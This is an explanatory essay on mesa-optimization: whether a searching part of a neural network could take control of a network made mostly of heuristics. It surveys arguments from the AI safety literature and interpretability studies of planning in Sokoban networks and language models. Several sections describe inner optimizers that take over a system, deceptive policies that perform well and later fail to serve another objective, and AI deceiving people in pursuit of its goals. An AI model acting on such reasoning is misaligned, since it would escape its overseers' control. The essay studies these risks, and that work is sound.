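# Whether an optimizing part of a neural network can steer the whole when the rest is mostly heuristics

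## What does it mean for part of a network to be an optimizer?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers do not choose the weights themselves but use a training procedure that adjusts them little by little until the program does well at some task, so the finished network may work in ways that nobody specified. AI safety researchers have long considered the possibility that a trained network might run its own search, in which it predicts where several possible actions would lead, compares the results and outputs the action that best serves some objective. But a network could also rely mostly on learned rules of thumb and contain one part that searches. Whether that part would control what the network does, or the rules of thumb would outweigh its effect, is a separate question.

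### A network that plays tic-tac-toe

Suppose a small network plays tic-tac-toe. Its input is the board, written as nine numbers: 1 for each of its own marks, −1 for each of the opponent's, and 0 for each empty square. It outputs a score, called a logit, for each square and plays the free square with the highest logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so a square with a logit of 2 gets about 7.4 times the probability of a square with a logit of 0.

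Each layer between the input and the output takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. Gradient descent sets the weights, starting from random values. It runs the network on a position and measures the error, which is how far the nine scores are from good ones. Then it calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions the network plays well, though no step assigns a job to any particular layer.

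In many modern networks, including the transformers behind language models, the layers share a workspace, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It is a running sum that starts as the encoded input. Each layer reads from it and adds a result, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream itself does no processing. The logits are computed from the final total. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers, with at most two layers and some standard components left out, and could rewrite their computation as a sum of separate paths from the input to the logits. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the tic-tac-toe network, one circuit might detect two of the opponent's marks in a line with the third square open, and add to that square's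 logit.

### Rules of thumb and search

That blocking circuit is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps a kind of input to a response without comparing the consequences of alternatives. "Take the center" and "prefer a corner" are also heuristics, and they usually work well.

The corner rule fails when the opponent has X in the top-left and bottom-right corners, the network has O in the center, and it is O's turn. O has nothing to block, and the rule raises the scores of the two free corners, both of which lose. If O takes the top right, X has to block at the bottom left and then holds three corners with two open lines between them. O can block only one of those lines. Taking an edge square would lead to a draw, because it makes a threat that X must answer on the opposite edge.

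An optimizer instead finds the edge move by searching. It tries each free square on an internal model of the board, works through the replies, scores the final positions and favors the square with the best guaranteed result. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) similarly defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This definition depends on a system's internal structure, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search; its designer did. With one more heuristic ("if the opponent holds opposite corners and you hold the center, take an edge"), the rule-based network would handle this position as well as the optimizer does, so its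 moves there would not reveal which kind of network it was.

The line between the two is blurrier than the example suggests. A circuit that scores each free square by how many winning lines it would open is, in a sense, comparing alternatives by one immediate consequence. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues concede in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a post based on one section of the paper, that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

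The post also explains why training might produce search at all. Tic-tac-toe needs none, since simple rules play it perfectly. Chess and Go have far too many positions for that approach to scale easily, and the best programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-written search. The reasoning comes with a toy model. Suppose training has a budget of *P* bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies, and suppose the environment has *N* kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Building a search that supplies *x* bits at run time uses up *f*(*x*) bits of the budget. Training spreads the rest over all the situations, while the search works in full on whichever one comes up, so each situation receives

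(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

As an invented example, let *P* be 10,000, and suppose that building a 5-bit search uses 2,000 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, pure heuristics get 1,000 bits for each kind and the mixture gets 805, so search isn't worth including. With 10,000 kinds, pure heuristics get 1 bit for each and the mixture gets 5.8.

One reader of the post objected that real tasks often share a policy, which breaks the model's central assumption. Another expected that a very large bundle of learned heuristics could play chess well. The reply to the second objection was that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, probably plays at about International Master level with its search switched off. According to the reply, heuristics do pretty well alone, and each addition of search improves the results. If so, training could naturally produce a mixture of the two.

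### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

The idea that one optimization process might produce another with different aims began as an analogy with evolution. On December 31, 2003, Wei Dai sent a message to the SL4 mailing list asking why humans are not faithful servants of their genes. Genes had given people hardwired desires, but technology such as birth control had made those desires easy to bypass. Dai expected a superintelligence to bypass its makers' constraints just as easily. The last paragraph of the message suggested that if such a system consisted of several internal agents, its builders could try to keep those agents from passing ideas to one another. Wei Dai's *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI* reprints the message, which Dai says has aged well apart from that paragraph. The message went mostly unnoticed, and Dai thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),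 a nonprofit, probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, a page on a website of explanatory articles, probably has the same date, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*. The Arbital page defines a daemon as a system that heavy optimization has turned into an optimizer in its own right. By this definition, humans are daemons of natural selection. The page describes an AI that optimizes one of its internal systems until a daemon emerges and takes over the AI.

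In February 2017 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, developed the idea of a daemon as a part gone wrong. Taylor's *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* models an agent as a tree, with one overall goal at the top, subagents with subgoals beneath it, and further subagents beneath those. The goal can become corrupted at every level, and a subagent with a corrupted goal is a daemon. An efficient agent would therefore spend some of its resources on defense, much as a whale's body does against cancer. A commenter doubted that well-built minds have this problem, because the low-level parts of the human brain that process vision never seem to try to take over.

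Hubinger and colleagues replaced this vocabulary in 2019, partly because "daemon" made the optimizer sound like a person. They call the training procedure the base optimizer. If the model it produces is itself an optimizer, they call that model a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The objective its search uses is the mesa-objective, which can differ from the training objective without anyone noticing. In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things does just as well as one that seeks doors, until it meets a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

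### Being an optimizer and containing one

The new vocabulary also shifted the focus from parts of an agent to whole networks. Taylor's daemons were parts of a larger agent. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that implements an optimization process, and they warn against reading it as a subagent that emerges inside a network.

A commenter on the *Conditions* post questioned whether the definition could maintain that distinction. The post had suggested that a network which learns to model people might reuse its machinery for reasoning about optimization to do some optimizing itself. The commenter noted that such a network would use the machinery for at least two jobs, predicting what other agents will do and planning toward its own objective. Training would then have produced a policy that decides how to use an optimizer, which looked more like the subagent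 picture. A reply argued that if the machinery is learned and entirely internal, the system can put it to any use. The commenter agreed that the machinery was learned, but said it seemed significant that the policy "contains an optimizer rather than being an optimizer".

This matters because one of the paper's main inferences depends on it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the mesa-objective determines the goal an observer would infer from the network's behavior. That follows if the output is whatever the search selects. They qualify the claim by saying that behavior will look goal-directed "to the degree that" the search systematically selects the output. In a network that merely contains a search, that degree could be anything from zero to one. For instance, the tic-tac-toe network might search for the opponent's best reply in order to block it. This would be a real search whose objective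 is a win for X, but the network as a whole would play to prevent that win.

Whether a network is an optimizer or merely contains one depends on how its heuristics affect the output, not on how many it has. Chess programs, for example, use learned heuristics within their search to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions. A network could devote nearly all its weights to heuristics like these and still be an optimizer. It merely contains one if other heuristics affect the output without going through the search.

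### Where the search can sit

Suppose the tic-tac-toe network has twelve layers and contains a search in this sense. The search might occupy a single circuit of a few components in each of several layers, while the other components in those layers run heuristics such as the corner rule and the blocking rule. All of these components add to the same residual stream, so the search can affect the network's output only through what it contributes to that sum.

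The search might instead fill a range of layers. For example, layers 1 to 4 might encode the board, layers 5 to 8 look ahead, and layers 9 to 12 turn the contents of the stream into scores. The search is then the only computation in layers 5 to 8, but it can only use the description of the board that the early layers supply, and the late layers can use, ignore or cancel its result.

The search might instead run only in a certain context, such as when two opposing marks are in opposite corners of the board, and add almost nothing otherwise. Within that context, it may determine every move. How much of the network's play it controls then depends on how often the context arises and on the mechanism that switches the search on, which may itself be a heuristic. These arrangements can also combine, as when a circuit in the middle layers runs only in endgames.

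### Four separate claims

People who describe an optimizer "inside" a network often conflate four claims: that the part exists, that it influences the output, that it decides the output when other parts disagree with it, and that its influence grows. The losing-corner position shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. The position has six free squares: two corners and four edges. Suppose the corner rule adds 2 to each corner's logit, the search adds some amount to each edge's logit, and nothing else contributes.

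| Search adds to each edge | Chance of a losing corner | Highest-scoring square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | a corner |
| 1 | 58% | a corner |
| 3 | 16% | an edge |

In the top row, the search may still run to completion and write its answer into a part of the residual stream that no later component reads. In the middle row, removing the search would visibly change the probabilities, but a network that plays its highest-scoring square would make the same blunder with or without it. The search determines the move only when its contribution to each edge exceeds 2. That threshold depends on the strength of the corner rule, so the search could determine the move in one kind of position but not in another.

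Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that the part exists, researchers have to find a computation inside the network that compares alternatives. To show that it influences the output, they can remove it (ablation) and see whether the output changes. Neither result establishes that the part decides the move. To show that, researchers need positions where the search and the heuristics favor different moves, because when the two agree, researchers can't tell from the network's choice which would have prevailed.

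Showing that the search's influence has grown requires measuring it at more than one point. Growth can mean that further training moves the network from the middle row of the table to the bottom one, that a search confined to one context starts to operate in others, or that small effects on single moves add up over a long task. Influence can also shrink. If training adds the rule about opposite corners, the network no longer needs the search in this position. Arbital's erupting daemon appears and takes control in what reads like a single event, whereas the tic-tac-toe network could stay in the middle row indefinitely.

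## Why expect a small optimizer to take over, and why expect it to be diluted?

The best-known argument that a small optimizer could end up controlling a larger system is the analogy with evolution. Arbital generalizes from it in roughly four steps:

1. Strong optimization can turn part of a system into an optimizer, provided the system is flexible enough to run almost any program.
2. Selection keeps that part because its goal happens to agree with whatever selection rewards.
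3. The part becomes much more capable, its circumstances change, and the agreement breaks down.
4. The part takes over the system and steers it toward its own goal.

Arbital dates the change in humans to when brains started to create and share ideas. It lists four conditions, any one of which would prevent the danger. The optimization could be too weak to produce an optimizer, which according to Arbital was true of every AI system at the time. The system could be too simple to contain one, like a three-layer network without loops. The AI could understand the problem well enough to avoid creating optimizing parts, or it could create only parts that share its goals and safety properties.

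Evolution supports the first three steps better than the last. A brain controls a body because nerves connect it to the muscles, and they did so long before any brain could plan. A search circuit has no comparable position by default, because it is one of many components that add to the residual stream. Having a different goal also doesn't make a part stronger. In a note on the Arbital page, a reader wondered how often the new optimizer would be more capable than the system that produced it, and had conflicting intuitions.

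### A planner inside an imitator

Perhaps a network needs no special pressure to acquire a planner, because learning to imitate people is enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, suggested this in a Twitter message in January 2023. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, call it the Rational Subroutine Argument and reconstruct it in two steps:

1. An imitator that can simulate humans reasoning from ends to means has that ability somewhere inside it.
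2. The subroutine that does this reasoning will probably discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, so it will take control.

The message, as Cohen and Hutter quote it, contains only the first step. They object that "means-end reasoning" can mean either what people do, fairly well and a bit lazily, or what an ideal planner would do, using every resource it could reach. Predicting people requires simulating the human kind of reasoning, and the argument includes no reason why simulating the ideal kind would help.

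Their more basic objection is that a planning subroutine returns a plan but doesn't normally carry it out. The subroutine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the available actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account. The subroutine returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something enters those keystrokes. Writing out the plan would also carry it out if the available actions were to write values into the memory of the machine running the subroutine, but an imitator has no use for such actions when it simulates a human.

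The objection is a good answer to the argument as stated, but it is weaker against networks whose outputs are actions. When a language model's text goes straight to software tools, those tools do send the emails, and the result depends on which goal the planner received. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators, and they consider long-term planning agents a serious danger.

### Looking for openings

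A third argument for takeover concerns what optimizers can do that heuristics can't. Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) describes an advanced AI as a general engine for "taking advantage of advantageous facts". On this view, an AI needs no special tendency to deceive people; it deceives them because doing so would in fact serve its objective.

The same reasoning could apply to part of a network. A search favors a useful action whatever makes it useful, so if a heuristic blocks one route, the search can find another. The heuristics don't look for ways around the search. Suppose the corner rule in tic-tac-toe outweighs the search whenever they disagree. A search that looks several moves ahead could still choose early moves that lead to positions where the best square is a corner, so that the rule helps it win.

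But the search can do this only if its model covers the relevant facts. Ordinary game search assumes that both sides will play their best moves, so it would not predict the network's blunders. To plan around the corner rule, it would need a model of the network that contains it. It also can't strengthen its connection to the output if it only compares moves on a board.

Cohen and Hutter use this type of reply against an argument Yudkowsky made in 2008. He argued that good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and that these decisions serve the goal of accuracy. On his argument, most goals are easiest to achieve by first taking control of humanity, so the part that makes these decisions would try to gain control.

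In reply, Cohen and Hutter compare two models that this part might have of its own actions. In the simpler model, a choice about attention changes only the computation. In the larger one, it also changes a physical computer and, through it, the outside world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because no earlier choice had a visible effect outside before the computation ended. But the larger model needs an extra component that links every possible choice, including those never made, to events in the world. They conclude that the part would have little reason to take the larger model seriously.

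That conclusion limits what the part would aim at, but not how much of the network it could direct. A small component that controls what the other components work on could have a large influence even if its only goal is a good prediction.

### Would an efficient network drop the optimizer?

Arguments against takeover often start from the extra computation an optimizer needs. In *Open question*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of logic gates without loops, and the smallest one has the fewest gates. Suppose a daemon predicts someone's behavior well, but only because it has worked out that good predictions serve its own ends. A circuit with the decision to predict well built in wouldn't need that reasoning, so it would be smaller and predict equally well, and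 it could never decide to stop. Christiano therefore suspected that the smallest circuit is free of daemons. Cohen and Hutter apply a similar idea to training, arguing that if a part only approves an imitator's output, a constant could replace it.

Christiano also saw why this would be hard to prove. The parts of a computation can be badly tangled, and in an extreme case the daemon could be cryptographically scrambled. Then no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into a smaller, daemon-free one, even if such a circuit exists.

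A reader proposed a counterexample in which the circuit must predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. If the opponent chooses moves by searching, the circuit may need to contain that search. To answer the objection that anyone who asks for a model of an adversary will get one, the reader added that the games change after training and that the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent imitates a different agent, which looks for a strategy whose best reply is as exploitable as possible. The smallest circuit that predicts these moves contains that agent. The circuit's user wins the training games by playing the best reply, but loses once the games change. Removing unnecessary reasoning doesn't help, because predicting the moves requires the adversary's reasoning.

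In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger reached a similar result without an opponent. He assumed that for some set of tasks, such as "classify this image according to this training data", the smallest circuit works by learning a policy from the data and then running it. He also assumed that on at least one of those tasks, the learned policy is deceptive, meaning it does well at first and later fails in a way that serves some other objective.

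Hubinger then combines the tasks into one. In a simplified version with *n* equally likely tasks, the combined task picks one at random and stays with it. If *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are a circuit's expected scores on the separate tasks, its expected score on the combined task is

(*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*.

A circuit's score on the combined task equals its average score over the separate tasks, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given average is also the smallest that reaches that score on the combined task. That circuit includes the learning procedure, which produces a deceptive policy whenever the bad task comes up. Although the outer circuit is as small as possible, the policies it finds don't have to be small.

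One reader pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception and never needs the circuit to search, so nearly everything depends on the assumptions. Another asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could have the right one built in. This reader argued that efficiency should remove a search for the same reason it removes deception, leaving only the answer. Hubinger replied that a table of stored answers grows with every new task, while a learning procedure doesn't. For example, gradient descent is hard to beat for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The reader agreed about the table but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to do better.

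The size of the task set probably matters most, as it did in the toy model, where search gave an advantage with 10,000 kinds of situation but not with 10. But real training doesn't select for the smallest circuit. Christiano thought the question about smallest circuits had little importance in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favor simple programs.

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training that favors compact policies should favor search, because a search is a compressed form of the policy it finds. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes this, since the shortest program for a job can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order, is probably the shortest way to describe sorting. Gradient descent instead works with a fixed budget of computation and memory, for instance 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications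 and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Search takes up part of this budget that a better set of heuristics could use. The post allows for exceptions such as random mazes, which have few regularities for a heuristic to exploit.

Some of the disagreement in the comments was about the word "search". In the post, it means a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. A critic used it for any general problem-solving method, and noted that people mostly solve hard problems by thinking about subproblems and analogies. Another commenter expected training to produce a mixture in which many heuristics make the search more efficient. The post's argument is much weaker against such a mixture.

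### Search as a stack of heuristics

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* goes further and expects no distinct search module. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who probably relies on heuristics developed over years of slower search rather than working through a tree of moves. The post expects networks to use a "complicated stack of heuristics" that borrows elements from several search methods.

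The reasons are mostly architectural. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat a layer until it finds an answer. Search methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many lines of play and keeps statistics on how they turn out, repeat the same operation many times. To imitate this, a network would have to learn similar machinery in several layers, which seems a poor use of space. An *n*-layer network that managed only *n* steps of tree search would probably do worse than one with good heuristics. A network can also perform several computations at once in the same components. Still, according to the post, a residual stream could support a limited search in which some layers propose actions and later layers evaluate them.

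The post makes several predictions that researchers can test:

- A network that learns small knapsack problems, where the task is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit, will not rediscover the standard exact methods. It will use heuristics that resemble parts of them.
- Networks that solve mazes or play chess will likewise not apply one search procedure again and again.
- When a general language model such as GPT-3 plays chess, most of its decisions will come from refined heuristics, without a call to an internal optimizer.
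- The same language model will use different circuits for chess and for Go, although one search method could handle both games.

One commenter expected the knapsack prediction to fail in networks with more layers than the maximum weight, because they would have room for an exact method. The reply was that this result would change the post's view of mesa-optimization "quite a bit". The commenter also cited experiments in which transformers learned from examples in their input about as well as a small network does after 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Researchers have since examined trained chess and maze networks directly.

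The predictions concern a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning one word at a time runs the whole network repeatedly. According to the post, this allows more complicated planning, and all the post's arguments would need rethinking if networks became more recurrent, meaning that they feed their results back into the same layers.

If the predictions are right, an optimizing part would be hard to find and remove. But search could determine most of a network's moves even if it is spread over every layer, and a separate module could have almost no effect. The post predicts that planning ability will increase gradually as models become more powerful.

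### Many influences, each with its own context

Shard theory offers a different reason to expect dilution. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes the version that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed for people. When someone finds a friend's smile rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke, making them more likely in similar situations. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. On this account, human values consist of many shards.

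In an interview, Filan (2023) and Pope discussed whether very capable AI will pursue a single goal coherently or have a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". In the second kind of network, an optimizing part would be one influence among many. It might be strong in the contexts where training rewarded it and inactive elsewhere.

But shard theory doesn't clearly favor dilution in the long run. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* reproduces a list of the theory's nine main theses, including that "agentic shards will seize power". An agentic shard pursues its goal strategically across contexts. Suppose a person has a habit of buying clothes when passing certain shops, but also a wish to save money that involves some planning. The wish can lead the person to take a different route home, so the habit is never triggered and receives no further reward.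 The habit can't keep the wish from being triggered in the same way.

In that discussion, one contributor thought that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, but expected more intelligent systems to become coherent maximizers by default. Another asked whether the theory is meant to describe only the period before the agentic shards win. The theory doesn't define a shard precisely, so it can't be used to predict how strategic a shard would have to be to win, or how long that would take.

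*Value Formation* gives a reason why the older heuristics might survive after a general planner develops. Much of what a network knows may exist only in its heuristics, as ways of doing things, and not in the world model that the planner uses. Replacing the heuristics with the planner alone would lose this knowledge and make performance worse. Gradient descent makes small changes that reduce the error right away, so it would not make that replacement. The planner would have to work with the heuristics, which could keep affecting what it does.

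### What the two sides assume

Much of the disagreement comes from four assumptions that the arguments seldom state.

In takeover arguments, the optimizer is usually a separate part of the network that has its own goal and passes its results to the rest. If the same components also run heuristics, as *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts, it makes less sense to ask whether one part overpowers the others, and the question becomes how far the network as a whole behaves like an optimizer.

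People also disagree about how much influence a small part can have. Dilution seems likely if every component adds a little to the output, because a small circuit then makes a small difference unless its contribution is unusually large. But if 1% of a network's components control which heuristics become active, they could determine the output while adding almost nothing to it directly, like the part that directs attention in Yudkowsky's argument.

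The arguments from evolution and from agentic shards assume that an optimizer's influence will grow. Arbital describes a rapid gain in ability, and the contributors who expect agentic shards to win think this will happen as systems become more intelligent. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* also predicts growth, but slow enough that researchers would have some time to study it. A network could have a useful planner for years without the planner gaining any control over tasks that heuristics already handle well.

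An optimizer can't take control later unless it persists through training. Christiano's argument and Cohen and Hutter's both give reason to doubt that a part would persist if it contributed only a decision to cooperate. They are much weaker for a planner that improves the network's answers, since removing it would raise the error. The same is true of any heuristics the planner depends on.

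## Do trained networks contain optimizing parts?

The best evidence that training can produce search comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network looks ahead. The network learned from rewards alone, without being given a search procedure or a model of how boxes move. It received 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for each step.

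The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which makes 96 in total. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board.

### How the Sokoban network finds a route

Most of the channels store future moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. In a "right" channel for boxes, a high number on a square means the network will push a box to the right from that square.

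Suppose there is clear floor between a box and a target to its right. The network plans the route with kernels, which are small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values on and around it:

1. Some kernels read the board and put positive values into the "right" channel near the box and near the target.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen both pieces, one square at a time. A box pushed right lands on the next square, so the forward kernel marks that square too. The backward kernel works from the target toward the box. Weaker kernels start a turn by passing the route to another direction's channel.
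3. Obstacles put negative values into the channels, which stops a route from growing through a wall. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along a blocked route. This erases its last few squares and lets an alternative grow.
4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. This is a winner-takes-all choice.
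5. Other channels copy the box's route, add the player's route to the box and pass the next move to the output.

The researchers tested several of these steps by interfering with them. In one large level, the search backward from the target ran into a dead end, and negative values from the wall erased that branch. When the researchers made those values positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a route had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The change kept the route from fading in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 49% in channels for the next ten or so moves, where negative values also have other functions. To test the winner-takes-all choice, they used a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route suppressed the other within two steps, but both stayed active when the researchers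 removed the kernels connecting the two channels.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already found plans in a network of the same type. They define a planner as something that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activity, to predict where the network would later push each box. Then they built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' patterns to the network's activity to mark the long route. Adding them in the last layer made the network push a box the long way in 81% of trials, compared with 4% for random patterns. The plans also improved when the researchers made the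 network wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it was using the time to search.

### A planner that fills most of the network

Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. To measure how much the network relies on them, they erased what the channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute their values from the board.

| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
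|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Erasing path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the same number of other channels. But 59 of the 96 channels (61%) are path channels, so the network is closer to being an optimizer than to containing a small one that steers a large collection of heuristics.

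The experiment measures what the channels remember, which is different from how much they control. The 37 other channels include eight that hold only the next move. Four of them mark it on the player's square, and four spread it across the whole grid for the output layers to read. Erasing their memory costs little because they have little to remember. In a second experiment, the researchers changed channels directly to make the network take a different action from the one it was about to take. Here the same eight channels had the most control:

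| Channels changed | Number of channels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, spread across the grid | 4 | 99.7% |
| Next move, on the player's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Box routes | 20 | 86.3% |
| Player routes | 10 | 53.2% |

The player routes score lower because they affect the move only when the player isn't pushing a box.

The two scores near 99% are weak evidence of planning. A network made entirely of heuristics would also have to pass its chosen move to the output, and overwriting the move at that point would work just as well. The 86.3% score for box routes is better evidence, because those channels hold plans for later moves. The experiment also shows that a few channels can control the output almost completely without doing any of the search.

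### Is the Sokoban planner an optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer that pursues a goal by acting. The network does compare routes and favor some over others. But the definition from Hubinger and colleagues also requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is less clear that the network has one. The nearest thing to a score is the strength of a route's values, which increases with targets and decreases with obstacles.

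This score doesn't match the training reward. Training penalized every step, so a score that matched the reward would be lower for longer routes. The researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. In ordinary play the network usually takes the shortest route, but only because routes grow one square at a time and the shortest tends to connect first. The learned objective therefore differs from the training objective, though this is harmless here.

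The search is made of parts that would count as heuristics on their own, so in this network, at least, heuristics and search are not separate components. Each kernel maps a local pattern to a response and makes no comparisons. The comparison comes from applying the same few kernels to the whole board many times.

The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the network's channels or explain when it switches from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. Some of this unexplained behavior may come from heuristics that affect the output without going through the search.

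### Plans inside language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The simplest way to look for a plan is to train a probe to predict a later word from the model's current activity. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain why a successful probe isn't enough to show that the model plans. A probe could predict the later outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model needs no plan. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

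Hanna and Ameisen therefore require a representation of a future word to have two effects. It must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but that would not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" next in any case.

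Five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest produced "an" reliably. In a similar test, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that answer to choose the verb, so they wrote "are" instead of "is".

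To find the plan, Hanna and Ameisen used auxiliary networks that split a model's activity into features, each ideally tied to one concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching such features off made successful models less likely to write "an", and multiplying their activity by five made unsuccessful models more likely to write it. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct. The plan mattered mainly when it conflicted with the model's tendency to write "a", the more common article.

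Rhymes require planning further ahead. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku on its interpretability website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", so the plan affected the earlier words as well as the rhyme. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote 25 other poems, and the line ended with the matching word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

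*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether 14 open models from three families plan a rhyme at the line break. Probes could read the coming rhyme there in the largest model of each family, but only one of these, Gemma-3-27B, clearly used it. When Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme (activation patching), Gemma-3-27B's rhyme changed in 63% of completions at the best layer. The same patch had almost no effect in the other models, but patching the last word of the first line usually changed the rhyme in all of them except the smallest. The models where this worked seem to look back at that word when they need a rhyme.

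In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) concluded more broadly, from 23 open models, that planning is universal from about 1 billion weights upward. They altered each model's activity at the last word of a couplet's first line, and the rhyme changed. This is weak evidence of a plan, because the same would happen in a model that only looked back at that word when it reached the rhyme. Their second test is more convincing. They removed the final word from second lines that a model had written and asked the model to complete them without seeing the first line. It restored the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words had been leading up to it.

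Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen-3. When they steered the models toward a new rhyme, the words the models wrote under that influence did not make the rhyme easier to reach, although results for larger models trended in that direction. Both studies found more planning in larger models, so their findings differ mainly on the model size at which planning begins. The open models they tested are small compared with the leading models of late 2026, which may well plan more.

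A few components may be enough to carry such a plan. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced about 90% of the effect at the line break to five attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Maar and colleagues found two heads in Gemma2 9B that accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. These heads can largely determine how a line ends, but they do so by copying information about the rhyme to the position where the model uses it.

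None of this amounts to an optimizer. A model that settles on "rabbit" and writes toward it has a target, but it may not have compared any alternatives. Claude comes closest, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time. But the evidence shows that these words became active because they rhymed, which a heuristic could do. The evidence doesn't show that the model worked out possible lines and chose the best.

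### Arithmetic from many small rules

Other research has found language models using heuristics for arithmetic, where one might have expected a single exact method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B they found a circuit accounting for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. In the circuit's middle and later layers, about 200 neurons (single units) per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers.

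The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer has a certain digit pattern. No single rule produces the answer 158, but many raise its logit slightly, and together they make it the highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

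They tested the explanation by removing neurons. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts from 95% by only 29 points on average, because other rules still supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen from several rules that applied to the same prompt, reduced accuracy almost to zero. Llama3-8B made mistakes when its rules together gave the correct answer too little support, not because too few rules applied to the prompt.

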